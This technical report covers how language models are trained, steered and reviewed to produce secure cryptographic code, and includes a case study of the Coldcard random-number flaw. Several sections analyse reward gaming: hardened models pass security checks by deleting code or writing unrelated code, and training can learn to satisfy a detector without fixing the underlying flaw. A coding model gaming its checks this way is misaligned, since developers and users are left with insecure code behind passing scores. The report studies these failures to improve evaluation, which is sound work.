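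*ProSec* (2024) gets more data by provoking the model. It invents coding tasks that are likely to produce flaws, collects flawed and fixed answers, and trains the model to prefer the fixes. This gave a training set seven times the size of SafeCoder's. A common method for such preference training, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log sigmoid( β [ log(π(F)/π₀(F)) − log(π(V)/π₀(V)) ] ),

where F is the fixed program, V is the vulnerable one, π is a program's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability before training, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The formula depends only on the gap between the two programs. If F becomes half as likely and V a hundred times less likely, the loss still falls. A model can therefore satisfy the objective while moving away from both programs towards a third that doesn't work.

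### Rewards for secure code

Reinforcement learning can reward code for being secure as well as for passing tests. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) based 60% of the reward on working code and 40% on passing Bandit. In a pilot with 20 prompts per model, Bandit found no problems in any program, so every program earned the full security score and training could not use that score to favor safer code. The tasks came from programming competitions, which rarely require a key or an unguessable value. A security reward needs tasks where the model could make the mistake it is meant to prevent.

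The reward also has to apply to the right part of the program. The choice between `random` and `secrets` involves only a few tokens in a program that may have hundreds, but a single score for the whole program applies to all of them. Quan and colleagues therefore use a teacher model to mark the tokens that implement a protection, and they give each marked token a bonus. If the program has a vulnerability, they spread a penalty over all its tokens.

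The SRCode method raised a 7B model's share of working and secure programs from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python and from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++. The C and C++ percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, so the gain there would be five tasks. With plain reinforcement learning, the share rose to 45.8% in Python and fell to 26.9% in C and C++, even though more of the model's code was rated secure in a separate test than before.

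PurpCode trains a model to analyse the security of a request before it writes code. *PurpCode* (2025) describes the 32B version as nearly perfect at secure code generation. When Quan and colleagues tested a 14B version, 52.0% of its Python programs and 25.0% of its C and C++ programs both worked and were secure. They give no figures for the same model without PurpCode's training, so these results don't show how the training affected its performance.

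Wu and colleagues' system, SecCoderX, replaces the static analyser with a trained reward model. Analysers are slow, and many can't process code that doesn't compile. The reward model checks the code for the specific weakness that each task is likely to provoke. It found 81% of the flaws in four test collections, but about four in ten of its alarms were false.

An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so SecCoderX also compares each answer with the one the model gave before training. The total reward is

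format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity).

Security is worth 2 for code that the reward model accepts and 0 otherwise. Length is worth 1 if the program is about as long as the original and −2 if it is much shorter or longer. Similarity compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1. A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of normal length earns 2, and an empty program earns −3.

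This reward suits repairs that barely change a program's structure, such as replacing `random` with `secrets`. It probably does less to encourage larger changes, such as moving a key out of the source and adding a way to replace it.

### The cost in working code

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder and ProSec on the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows each method's average result on two security benchmarks and its score on HumanEval+, a general coding test.

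| Training | Secure | Functionality score | Secure and working | HumanEval+ solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% |

SafeCoder and ProSec both made the model produce far fewer usable secure programs. SecCoderX gained 3.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as about 10%, relative to the starting rate. Wu and colleagues have a rival method and trained the ProSec version themselves, so a better-tuned ProSec might lose less. Quan and colleagues, who also have a rival method, found a smaller loss from SafeCoder in Python, from 45.0% to 43.5%, but a large one in C and C++, from 28.9% to 19.2%.

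General coding tests can miss this kind of damage. ProSec did not change the first-attempt HumanEval+ score of another model, CodeLlama-7B. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 57% to 35%, and its functionality score on one of the security benchmarks fell from 36% to 14%.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found that when hardened models passed security checks without doing the task, they had often deleted the vulnerable lines or written unrelated code. In one example, a method that restricts a model's choice of tokens left only the imports and the function's first line.

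Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN and SafeCoder, two models trained to write secure code, on 67 Python tasks with ten answers each. CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's answers and 64.8% of SafeCoder's secure, but only 5.8% and 3.0% passed tests for both function and security. These results don't show how much of the failure came from the security training, because the researchers didn't test the same models without it. The models were weak to begin with, and a limit of 300 tokens for SVEN and 256 for SafeCoder may have cut some programs short. The paper also gives rates of 7.0% and 10.2% for a stricter count, which should include only programs that passed those tests and every analyser. A stricter count can't give higher rates for the same answers, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or follow a different definition.

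### Learning the detector instead of the principle

When a detector supplies the reward, training favours whatever the detector accepts. Consider this line:

```python
key = hashlib.sha256(b"my-app").digest()
```

A rule that looks for text used directly as a key misses a key computed from a fixed value in the code. That key is still a constant, and anyone with the code can compute it. A model that learns to write keys this way instead of as plain literals satisfies the rule without improving security.

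Training a model to pass an analyser can increase the share of programs with flaws that the analyser misses, even if the model learns no new way to evade detection. Suppose 60% of its programs are sound, 32% have a flaw that the analyser detects, and 8% have one that it misses. If training eliminates the detected flaws and the other programs keep their relative shares, then 60/68 = 88% of programs are sound and 8/68 = 12% have a hidden flaw. Training has cut the true flaw rate from 40% to 12%, but the analyser detects none of the remaining flaws, and hidden flaws have risen from 8% of programs to 12%.

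How much a detector misses depends on the code. Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL's results matched a manual check on 37 of 40 programs, and it missed two of the 21 flawed ones. In the Rust study, CodeQL missed both critical flaws.

A held-out test can show what the model learned if it uses a different kind of detector from the one used in training. For example, if the reward came from static rules against `random` and literal keys, the test could use the executable checks described earlier, which fix the seed or compare two installations. If the flaw rate fell by 30 percentage points under the static rules but only five under the executable checks, most of the apparent gain would be specific to the rules.

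Developers can also leave a whole type of flaw, such as repeated nonces, out of training and then measure how often the model produces it. The test should include harmless cases, because a model that has learned only to avoid the word `random` may avoid it even when shuffling quiz questions.

Some of the evidence for SecCoderX meets part of this standard. SecCoderX's training reward came from a trained model, while the CWEval benchmark tests code by running it. The share of CWEval tasks with secure answers rose from 33.6% to 38.7%, or six more tasks out of 119, so the model had learned more than how to score well with its reward model. The combined score for secure and working code rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

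SVEN's training was less robust than SafeCoder's to changes in wording. When Tessa and colleagues rephrased the comments in the prompts as a novice's informal questions, the share of SVEN's code rated secure fell by about nine percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for SafeCoder.

### Steering a model while it writes

CrypSteer, the method in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, was designed for cryptographic code and doesn't retrain the model. The researchers, at the University of Auckland, began with pairs of programs that do the same task but differ in one security choice, such as how the program gets its key:

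```python
key = secrets.token_bytes(32)                      # secure
key = "correct-horse-battery-staple-123".encode()  # misuse
```

Five GPT models wrote 12,000 original programs, 300 for each combination of four languages (Java, TypeScript, C# and Python) and ten misuse categories adapted from Mousavi and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a secure and a flawed version of each program in each of four layouts, which gave 48,000 pairs. For example, one layout puts the key in a named variable and another puts it directly inside the encryption call.

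The researchers ran these programs through five open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. For each token a model processes, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers chose one layer near the middle of each model and averaged its activations over each program's tokens. They subtracted the flawed version's average from the secure version's to get a repair vector, which describes how fixing the flaw changes the activations. They then averaged the repair vectors for the four layouts to get one per original program.

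The vectors for repairing the same flaw were similar across programming languages. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.61 to 0.69 across the five models. For different flaws in the same language, it was only 0.10 to 0.13, but even that small overlap meant one direction might help with all ten categories.

To find that direction, the researchers scaled every repair vector to length 1, so that large changes would not dominate. They then looked for directions v of length 1 that gave a high average value of

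(u · v)²,

where u is a scaled repair vector. Squaring makes v and its opposite equally good, so they compared both signs of the ten leading directions and kept the one that pointed towards the secure version in the most misuse categories.

While the model writes a new program, CrypSteer changes the chosen layer's activations h at every token:

h′ = h + ασv.

Here σ is the typical spread of the program averages at that layer, and α sets the strength. The main tests used α = 1. Each model wrote 6,000 programs with steering and 6,000 without.

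| Model | Secure choice, before → after | Secure and structurally valid, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 61.9% → 68.7% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

The share of secure choices rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points, and the share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose by 2.32 to 9.67 points. A structurally valid program parses or compiles and connects suitable library calls in a sensible order. The 2.32-point gain, for Qwen2.5-Coder, was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Nobody ran the programs, so some may not work.

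The results for individual flaws are more useful here than the totals, so the next table shows the five models' average secure rate in each of the six categories closest to this report's subject.

| Flaw | Secure before | Secure after | Change in each model, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose generator | 62% | 65% | +1.7 to +4.8 |
| Predictable key | 40% | 50% | +3.8 to +14.7 |
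| Predictable IV in CBC mode | 53% | 60% | +3.5 to +10.5 |
| Predictable salt | 53% | 65% | −6.0 to +21.5 |
| Too few iterations | 58% | 72% | +3.2 to +22.8 |
| Hardcoded password | 25% | 34% | +2.7 to +17.8 |

Steering barely improved the choice of random number generator, and DeepSeek's salts became less secure with steering. Hardcoded passwords remained the weakest category, which matches the earlier Java results. The count of secure programs excludes both flawed programs and those that the automatic checks couldn't classify, so the remaining programs in each row are not all flawed.

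CrypSteer still raised secure choices by 3.9 to 13.2 percentage points when the data used to find the steering direction excluded the target flaw. The direction therefore captures something that different repairs have in common. However, every condition was judged using the same labelling rules, and the layer and steering strength were still chosen using all ten categories.

Those rules are lenient. They count AES in CBC mode with a random IV as secure, although CBC alone doesn't detect tampering. The pairs used to teach the model to avoid ECB have CBC as the secure version, so steering towards unauthenticated encryption can count as a success. The rules also accept a thousand iterations for a password-based key, as the earlier Java studies did. None of the ten categories covers repeated nonces in AES-GCM, so the study provides no evidence on that flaw. Within these rules, the labels seem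 reliable, since one author checked 600 programs and agreed with 97% of the security labels.

The elaborate search for a direction may also be unnecessary. Averaging the scaled repair vectors gave almost the same results, and the share of secure and valid programs showed no statistically significant difference for any model.

Doubling the strength made more programs structurally invalid and lowered the combined rate in four of the five models. The researchers didn't try larger models, where there may be less to gain. GPT-5.5, for example, already made no detected mistakes in its Java random-number programs. They also didn't compare steering with a specific warning in the prompt, which is easier to add and doesn't require access to the model's activations. They caution that someone could steer a model in the reverse direction to make its code less secure.

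### What laboratories disclose

The experiments above mostly used small open-weight models, because outsiders can't retrain or steer a model without its weights. These experiments don't show how laboratories train their commercial assistants. DeepSeek has said that code made up 87% of the two trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-Coder, but Improta and colleagues couldn't obtain that data to measure how much of the code was flawed. They note that the training sets of commercial code generators are usually not public.

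Without access to the training data and rewards, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-5.5's good results on random numbers came from training for secure code or from general improvement. Anyone assessing a vendor's claim that its assistant writes secure code should ask which detector supplied the training signal and which produced the published score. If the same detector did both, the score can't show whether the assistant learned to write secure code or only to pass that detector's checks.

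## Reviewing the code before release

Published flaw rates describe an assistant's average output, so a reviewer still has to check each program. The procedure below traces keys, nonces and other sensitive values through the program, because flaws in handling them often involve several files that look fine separately.

1. List every place where the program needs a random value, a nonce or a key.
2. Trace each value back to whatever produces it.
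3. Run static rules and a secret scanner.
4. Run the program twice, restart it, and compare the keys and nonces.
5. Have a specialist read whatever the first four steps left unsettled.

The list comes first because the other steps work through it. A scanner that reports no problems may never have examined the password-reset code, and nobody would notice the omission without a list that includes that code.

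### List the values

Searching the code for generators, encryption calls and words like `token` and `salt` finds most of the values that need review. It misses values that should be random but aren't, such as an invitation code built from a user's number and the date without a generator. To find these, the reviewer should also go through the program's features and ask where guessing a value would let someone in.

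For the file-encryption program at the start of this report, the list is short:

| Value | Requirement | Source | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Hard to guess | The user | Many files |
| Salt | Different for each file | `secrets.token_bytes(16)` | One file |
| Key | Hard to guess | Password and salt, through PBKDF2 | One file |
| Nonce | Never repeats under one key | `secrets.token_bytes(12)` | One encryption |

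The last column makes later changes easier to review. If someone speeds the program up by deriving one key for a whole folder, the key's entry changes from "one file" to "many files", and the reviewer can see that the nonce needs to be checked again.

### Trace each value to its source

The Coldcard is a device from Coinkite that keeps Bitcoin keys offline. Its main chip has a hardware generator that takes random bits from physical noise. From March 2021 to July 2026, new recovery phrases came instead from a software generator whose output could be guessed, and nobody reported the problem until thieves began emptying wallets.

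Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) traces the fault to a change of library. The new library, libNgU, calls a function named `rng_get()` that another part of the firmware has to supply. MicroPython, the small version of Python that runs on the device, has two versions of that function, one that reads the hardware generator and one that uses a general-purpose generator named Yasmarang. Coinkite's developer had written separate code for the hardware generator, so he set MicroPython's hardware option to 0, thinking this would leave out both versions, but the setting selected Yasmarang.

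libNgU had a safeguard against this, which in simplified form was:

```c
#ifndef MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG
#error "no hardware generator"
#endif
```

These lines stop the build if the option doesn't exist. It did exist, with the value 0, so the build went ahead.

The firmware still contained the developer's hardware code, and less important features still used it. Reviewers had confirmed that the code was there but had not checked which function the wallet code reached. A reviewer who traced only the less important features would have found nothing wrong, so the list has to include every place.

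Estimates of how much entropy the phrases have differ. Coinkite puts it at about 40 bits on the older Mk2 and Mk3 models and 72 bits on later ones, against a target of 128. *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an independent investigation by the payments company Block, explains that the later models mix in output from a separate security chip but keep only 32 bits of it. The rest of the uncertainty comes from device and timing values. Counting every combination of those values gives a ceiling of about 73 bits, but Block warns that they are correlated and that an attacker may be able to work some of them out. Coinkite's 72-bit estimate is probably too optimistic because it is so close to that ceiling.

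The thefts began on 29 July 2026. Coinkite found the flaw the next day and released corrected firmware on 31 July. Galaxy Research counted 1,778.84 bitcoin stolen from more than 8,600 addresses, according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026). Faisal's *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (2026) puts their value at the time at about $112.7 million, while an early report by Fortune (2026) put the loss at nearly $116 million. As with the CryptoJS flaw, the update protects only new phrases.

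No coding assistant is known to have contributed to this flaw. Coinkite's developer wrote that he set the option himself, and he did so a few months before GitHub first previewed Copilot. But an agent that swaps one library for another can make the same mistake, and every functional test would still pass.

A trace therefore has to end in the program that actually runs. Coinkite's build now fails unless its own hardware code supplies `rng_get()` and MicroPython's fallback supplies nothing. Coinkite's *Current Security Status* reports that an outside researcher watched the chip running the repaired firmware and saw eight reads of the hardware generator when the device asked for a 32-byte seed. Each read returns four bytes, so eight reads account for the whole seed.

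Ordinary applications can use a similar check. This Python test replaces the secure generator with a fixed marker and looks for the marker in the finished token:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_token_source():
    with patch("secrets.token_urlsafe", return_value="MARKER"):
        assert "MARKER" in make_token()
```

If `make_token` falls back to `random`, the marker is missing and the test fails. The test also fails for some sound programs, such as one that hashes the value or uses another function from the `secrets` module, so the reviewer has to adapt it to the code. If a library generates the value internally, the reviewer also has to trace it into the installed version of that library, as the CryptoJS thefts showed.

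### Why statistical tests don't help

The Coldcard firmware checked its random numbers. One check rejected the generator's output if the same number came up twice in a row. Another required a new seed to contain more than four different byte values. Yasmarang passes both easily, and Faisal reports that more thorough statistical tests couldn't distinguish the faulty output from secure output.

A statistical test measures features of the output, such as the share of ones or the lengths of runs of identical bits. A good algorithm produces output with the features expected of random data from almost any seed. For example, a program can hash the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with SHA-256 and join the results. The output should pass the usual tests, but it has no entropy because anyone who knows the method can reproduce it.

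There are 2^256 possible 32-byte values, but a generator with 2^40 possible seeds can produce at most 2^40 of them, or one in every 2^216. Hashing the output, as the Coldcard did, doesn't increase the number of possible values. To detect the problem, a test would have to check whether a value belongs to this small set. An attacker can do that by running the generator on every seed, but a general statistical test isn't designed for any particular generator.

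Looking for repeats is no more practical. If all 2^40 seeds are equally likely, a tester needs about

1.18 × √(2^40) ≈ 1.2 million

fresh seeds for an even chance of seeing one twice. At ten seconds per seed, that takes about 143 days. It's much quicker to hold the suspected inputs fixed, such as the clock, and see whether the same "random" value comes out again.

### Static rules and where they lose track

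Static analysers are fast and cheap enough to run on every change. They differ mainly in how far they can follow a value. The Java lines below disguise a constant key by hashing it:

```java
String label = "reports-v2";
byte[] material = MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256").digest(label.getBytes());
SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec(material, "AES");
```

Semgrep compares code with patterns that look like code. A pattern for text placed directly inside `SecretKeySpec(...)` catches the simplest hardcoded key but misses this hashed version. Someone could write a second pattern for it, but each new variation would need another. Semgrep can also track values through code, although its free edition does so mostly within a single function.

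CodeQL turns the program into a database of functions, calls and values. A query searches that database for paths from a source, such as a constant, to a sink, such as the key argument of an encryption call. CodeQL can find the disguised key if the query specifies that the output of `digest` depends on its input. It can't follow a value through a library function that the query doesn't describe. It can also raise false alarms, as it did over a zero-filled array in the Rust study.

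CryptoGuard works on compiled Java. Masood and Vargas Martin explain in *Beyond Rules* that it traces the values in security-related calls backwards and forwards through the program, a technique called slicing. Programs contain many constants that don't affect security, such as array lengths, so CryptoGuard applies further rules to discard them. It flags the obsolete cipher DES when the code has `"DES"`, but an earlier study found that it missed `"des"`, which Java treats as the same cipher.

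CogniCrypt instead uses rules that describe correct use, including which calls a program may make, in what order and with which values. The rules are written in a special-purpose language called CrySL, and the tool flags any code that breaks them. A rule that key material must come from an approved generator or key derivation function catches the disguised key even if nobody anticipated the disguise. The same rule can also flag a good key that the program loads from a secrets manager, because the analyser can't determine how the key was generated.

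None of these tools can reliably trace a value beyond the files they read. The contents of an environment variable, the number of running copies and the library version on the server are all outside those files. A build setting can be too, as it was on the Coldcard. When a trace ends there, the reviewer should mark that entry on the list as unresolved instead of treating the lack of a warning as a pass.

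The secret scanner looks only for strings that match the key formats of known services or that look random. A typed phrase such as `ThisIsASecretKey` does neither, so finding it usually takes a static analysis rule or a human reviewer. The scanner should search the repository's history as well as the current files.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review unfamiliar code without a rule written for it, so it might find flaws that static analysers miss. In 2024, Firouzi and colleagues reported that a carefully worded prompt could enable ChatGPT to outperform leading static tools on CryptoAPI-Bench, a set of small Java programs with known answers. In a broader comparison published in 2025, Masood and Vargas Martin concluded that GPT-4o-mini surpassed the static tools on that set.

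They used 181 programs from CryptoAPI-Bench, 144 of them flawed, and 975 from a test suite by OWASP, 477 of them flawed. The counts in the paper give these rates:

| Tool | CryptoAPI-Bench: flawed programs flagged | CryptoAPI-Bench: sound programs flagged | OWASP: flawed programs flagged | OWASP: sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoGuard | 83% | 51% | 92% | 5% |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 78% | 76% | 54% | 40% |
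| Snyk Code | 65% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged every sound program in both sets. Its reported win on CryptoAPI-Bench comes from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed flaws).

GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 87.6%, and CryptoGuard scored 84.8%. Flagging every program without reading it would score slightly higher than both, at 88.6%, because it would find all 144 flaws with 37 false alarms. Four-fifths of the programs were flawed, so false alarms had little effect on the score.

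CryptoGuard was clearly the best of the four on the OWASP set, which is more balanced. Masood and Vargas Martin attribute the model's false alarms to its tendency to recommend good practice even when nothing was wrong. The answer format may also have contributed, because the models had to name a method, a line and a cause, which could encourage them to report a problem where there was none.

A third set, MASC, contains misuses rewritten to evade detectors. In one, the program computes the cipher name as `"AES".replace("A", "D")`, which gives `DES`. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged all 29 flawed programs, but they also flagged the only sound one. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the sound program and missed six flaws. A single sound program provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The researchers did not run the static tools on this set, so the results can't support their conclusion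 that GPT-4o-mini outperformed those tools on it.

All these models date from 2024. Current ones are much stronger, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, found a nonce fault in wolfSSL, a mature library. But no published benchmark from 2026 seems to measure how often current models find such flaws in whole projects, or how many false alarms they raise.

The Coldcard case offers informal evidence that AI review can miss a serious flaw. Faisal reports that the independent researcher Rob Hamilton examined the firmware with an OpenAI security tool in May and June 2026. The tool raised 85 possible issues but missed the flaw that enabled the thefts. Coinkite's own AI review, run in the weeks before the thefts, also missed it. Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* reports that the company later tried Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 on the code, and none of them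 caught the flaw.

Coinkite has an interest in showing that the flaw was hard to find, and its statement includes neither the prompts nor details of what the models had access to. A model given only the wallet code could not have determined which version of `rng_get()` the build would use. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that several developers quickly reproduced the attack with help from frontier models, but reproducing a known attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

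Whether the thieves used AI is unknown. Coinkite first wrote that it had to assume they did. By November, it was calling this "a plausible hypothesis, not an attribution" in its postmortem, as quoted by Faisal. CoinLab notes that the postmortem offers no evidence for the hypothesis.

It makes sense to give an AI reviewer one entry from the list at a time, along with the build files, and ask which compiled function supplies those bytes and what determines that. A general request to find security problems leaves the model to choose where to look. Coinkite advises teams to test their AI reviewers at the boundaries between a project and the outside code it includes. A team can do this by planting a flaw on a separate branch, such as a build option that selects the wrong generator. If the reviewer misses the planted flaw, a lack of reported problems in the real code is very weak evidence that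 the code is safe.

### Run it twice

The tester next compares what the program does with what the list requires by running it, restarting it, and then installing it from scratch on another machine.

| Value | After a restart | On a second installation |
|---|---|---|
| Key for stored data | The same, or old data is unreadable | Different |
| Nonce | Different from every earlier one under that key | May repeat, if the key is different |
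| Salt | New for each new password | New for each new password |
| Login token | Different | Different |

The tester has to compare nonces together with their keys. If the test version of the program records a short hash of the key with each message, a few lines of Python find the repeats:

```python
from collections import Counter

def reused(records):
    counts = Counter((r.key_hash, r.nonce) for r in records)
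    return [pair for pair, n in counts.items() if n > 1]
```

Key hashes should be recorded on a test system with throwaway keys, because an attacker could use the hash of a guessable key to check guesses. The records should cover at least one restart, two copies of the program running at the same time, and, if the program keeps a counter, a restored backup.

With sound random 96-bit nonces, the chance of any repeat among 1,000 messages is about 10^6 / 2^97, or less than one in 10^23, so a repeat in this test indicates a real fault rather than bad luck. If someone makes the nonce in the file-encryption program constant, the function correctly reports nothing when each file has its own key, but reports the repeat when all the files in a folder share a key.

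Comparing outputs for repeats can't detect a generator with a guessable seed. In such a test, a Coldcard would very likely have produced a different wallet seed each time.

### What a specialist adds

By this point, most entries on the list should have a known source and a test. The specialist's time is best spent on the rest, such as a key whose origin no tool could trace, a counter that depends on a database, or flagged code that may be harmless.

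In 2025 the web infrastructure company Cloudflare published a library for OAuth, the standard that lets one application act for a user in another without learning the user's password. According to the library's introduction, Claude wrote most of the code and Cloudflare's engineers reviewed it thoroughly. They also kept many of their prompts in the commit history, so outsiders can see which parts came from the model and which from correction.

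Neil Madden, a security specialist who has written a book on the subject, published his own review that June. He found that the token-generating function picked characters unevenly because it used the remainder shortcut described earlier, and that the fault seemed to date from the first commit. He didn't think anyone could exploit it, which fits the earlier arithmetic, but he objected that careful specialists reading every line should have caught such a well-known mistake.

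The same library encrypts some stored data with AES-GCM and a nonce of twelve zero bytes. This is safe because the code generates a new key for each piece of data and uses it for only one encryption, so the nonce never repeats under a key. A static rule for constant nonces would still flag the code, and a hurried reviewer might agree with it. A specialist can accept the code, but should also document that each key must be used only once, because a later change that reuses a key would be disastrous.

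The library also had a more serious flaw, unrelated to randomness. After a user logs in, an OAuth server sends a code to an address that the application registered in advance. Cloudflare's library failed to check the address against the registered ones, so an attacker could in some circumstances have the code sent elsewhere. According to the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2025-4143, the library's author knew the requirement well and thought about it during the design, but forgot to make sure that the check was in the code. Because a missing check leaves no suspicious line to notice, a reviewer who works from a list of requirements will find the gap more easily than one who asks whether each existing line is correct.

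### What a proof adds

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to check code on every input the proof covers, rather than testing it on examples. It used to be far too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now help write these proofs, and a computer can check each one, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

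The value of a proof depends on which statement someone chose to prove. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error rules out a large class of attacks, but it doesn't show whether a key is guessable.

Proofs about encryption usually have a condition at the front:

if K is uniformly random and no nonce repeats, then an attacker's advantage is at most ε.

A security theorem that assumes a random key does not apply to a program whose faulty generator can produce only 2^40 different keys. The theorem is still true, but its condition fails. Proving it again more carefully would not help, because someone has to establish separately that the program's key is random.

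Part of that can be proved too. In 2021, an attempt to prove that the Coldcard's complete firmware takes every byte of a new seed from the hardware generator would have failed. But someone would have had to think of proving this and include the build settings in the model. A proof that the `Sealer` class from the section on nonces never repeats a nonce would succeed for a single object but would not cover the restart that causes a repeat. A proof about software cannot establish that the physical noise is random, which takes measurement and engineering.

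### How the layers combine

Using several imperfect checks can find more flaws than using any one of them, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 programs and 36 have a critical flaw in a key, nonce or random number, matching the 3.6% rate in the Rust study. The detection rates below are illustrative, since no study has measured them for current tools.

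| Check | Flawed programs it finds | Sound programs it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 60% | 5% |
| AI reviewer | 60% | 20% |
| Running the program twice | 45% | 1% |

If the checks fail independently, the number of flawed programs that get past all three is

36 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 3.2.

The number of sound programs with at least one alarm is

964 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 239.

A specialist would then have about 272 programs to read, of which 33 are flawed. The rest are false alarms, mostly from the AI reviewer. Dropping the AI reviewer would cut the false alarms to 57, but would let about 7.9 flawed programs through instead of 3.2.

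Now suppose that nine of the 36 flaws depend on something that none of the checks examines, such as a build setting. The checks can have exactly the same overall detection rates as before if they find 80%, 80% and 60% of the other 27 flaws. The number that escape becomes

9 + 27 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.40 ≈ 9.4,

which is three times as many. Nothing in the table of detection rates would reveal the difference.

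A common way to estimate how many flaws remain would also miss the shared blind spot. If two independent checks find a and b flaws, with c in common, the total is about a × b / c. Static rules and the AI reviewer each find 21.6 flaws on average. If the checks are independent, they have 12.96 in common, and the formula correctly gives 36. With the shared blind spot, they have 17.28 in common, and the formula gives 27, which leaves out the nine flaws that neither check can detect.

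CoinLab reports that the Coldcard went through at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026, and that all of them missed the flaw. If each review had independently had a 20% chance of finding it, the chance of all 15 missing it would have been only 3.5%. Either each review's chance was much lower or the reviews shared a blind spot. Coinkite says reviewers verified the hardware code without checking whether the wallet called it, which suggests a shared blind spot.

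In the example, a fourth check with the same blind spot would catch at most 0.4 more flawed programs on average, even if it caught every other kind of flaw. A check of the build that found only half of the nine hidden flaws would catch 4.5. The specialist should also read some of the programs that pass all three checks. There are about 735 of these in the second case, and a random sample of 100 has roughly a three-in-four chance of including at least one flaw that the checks missed.
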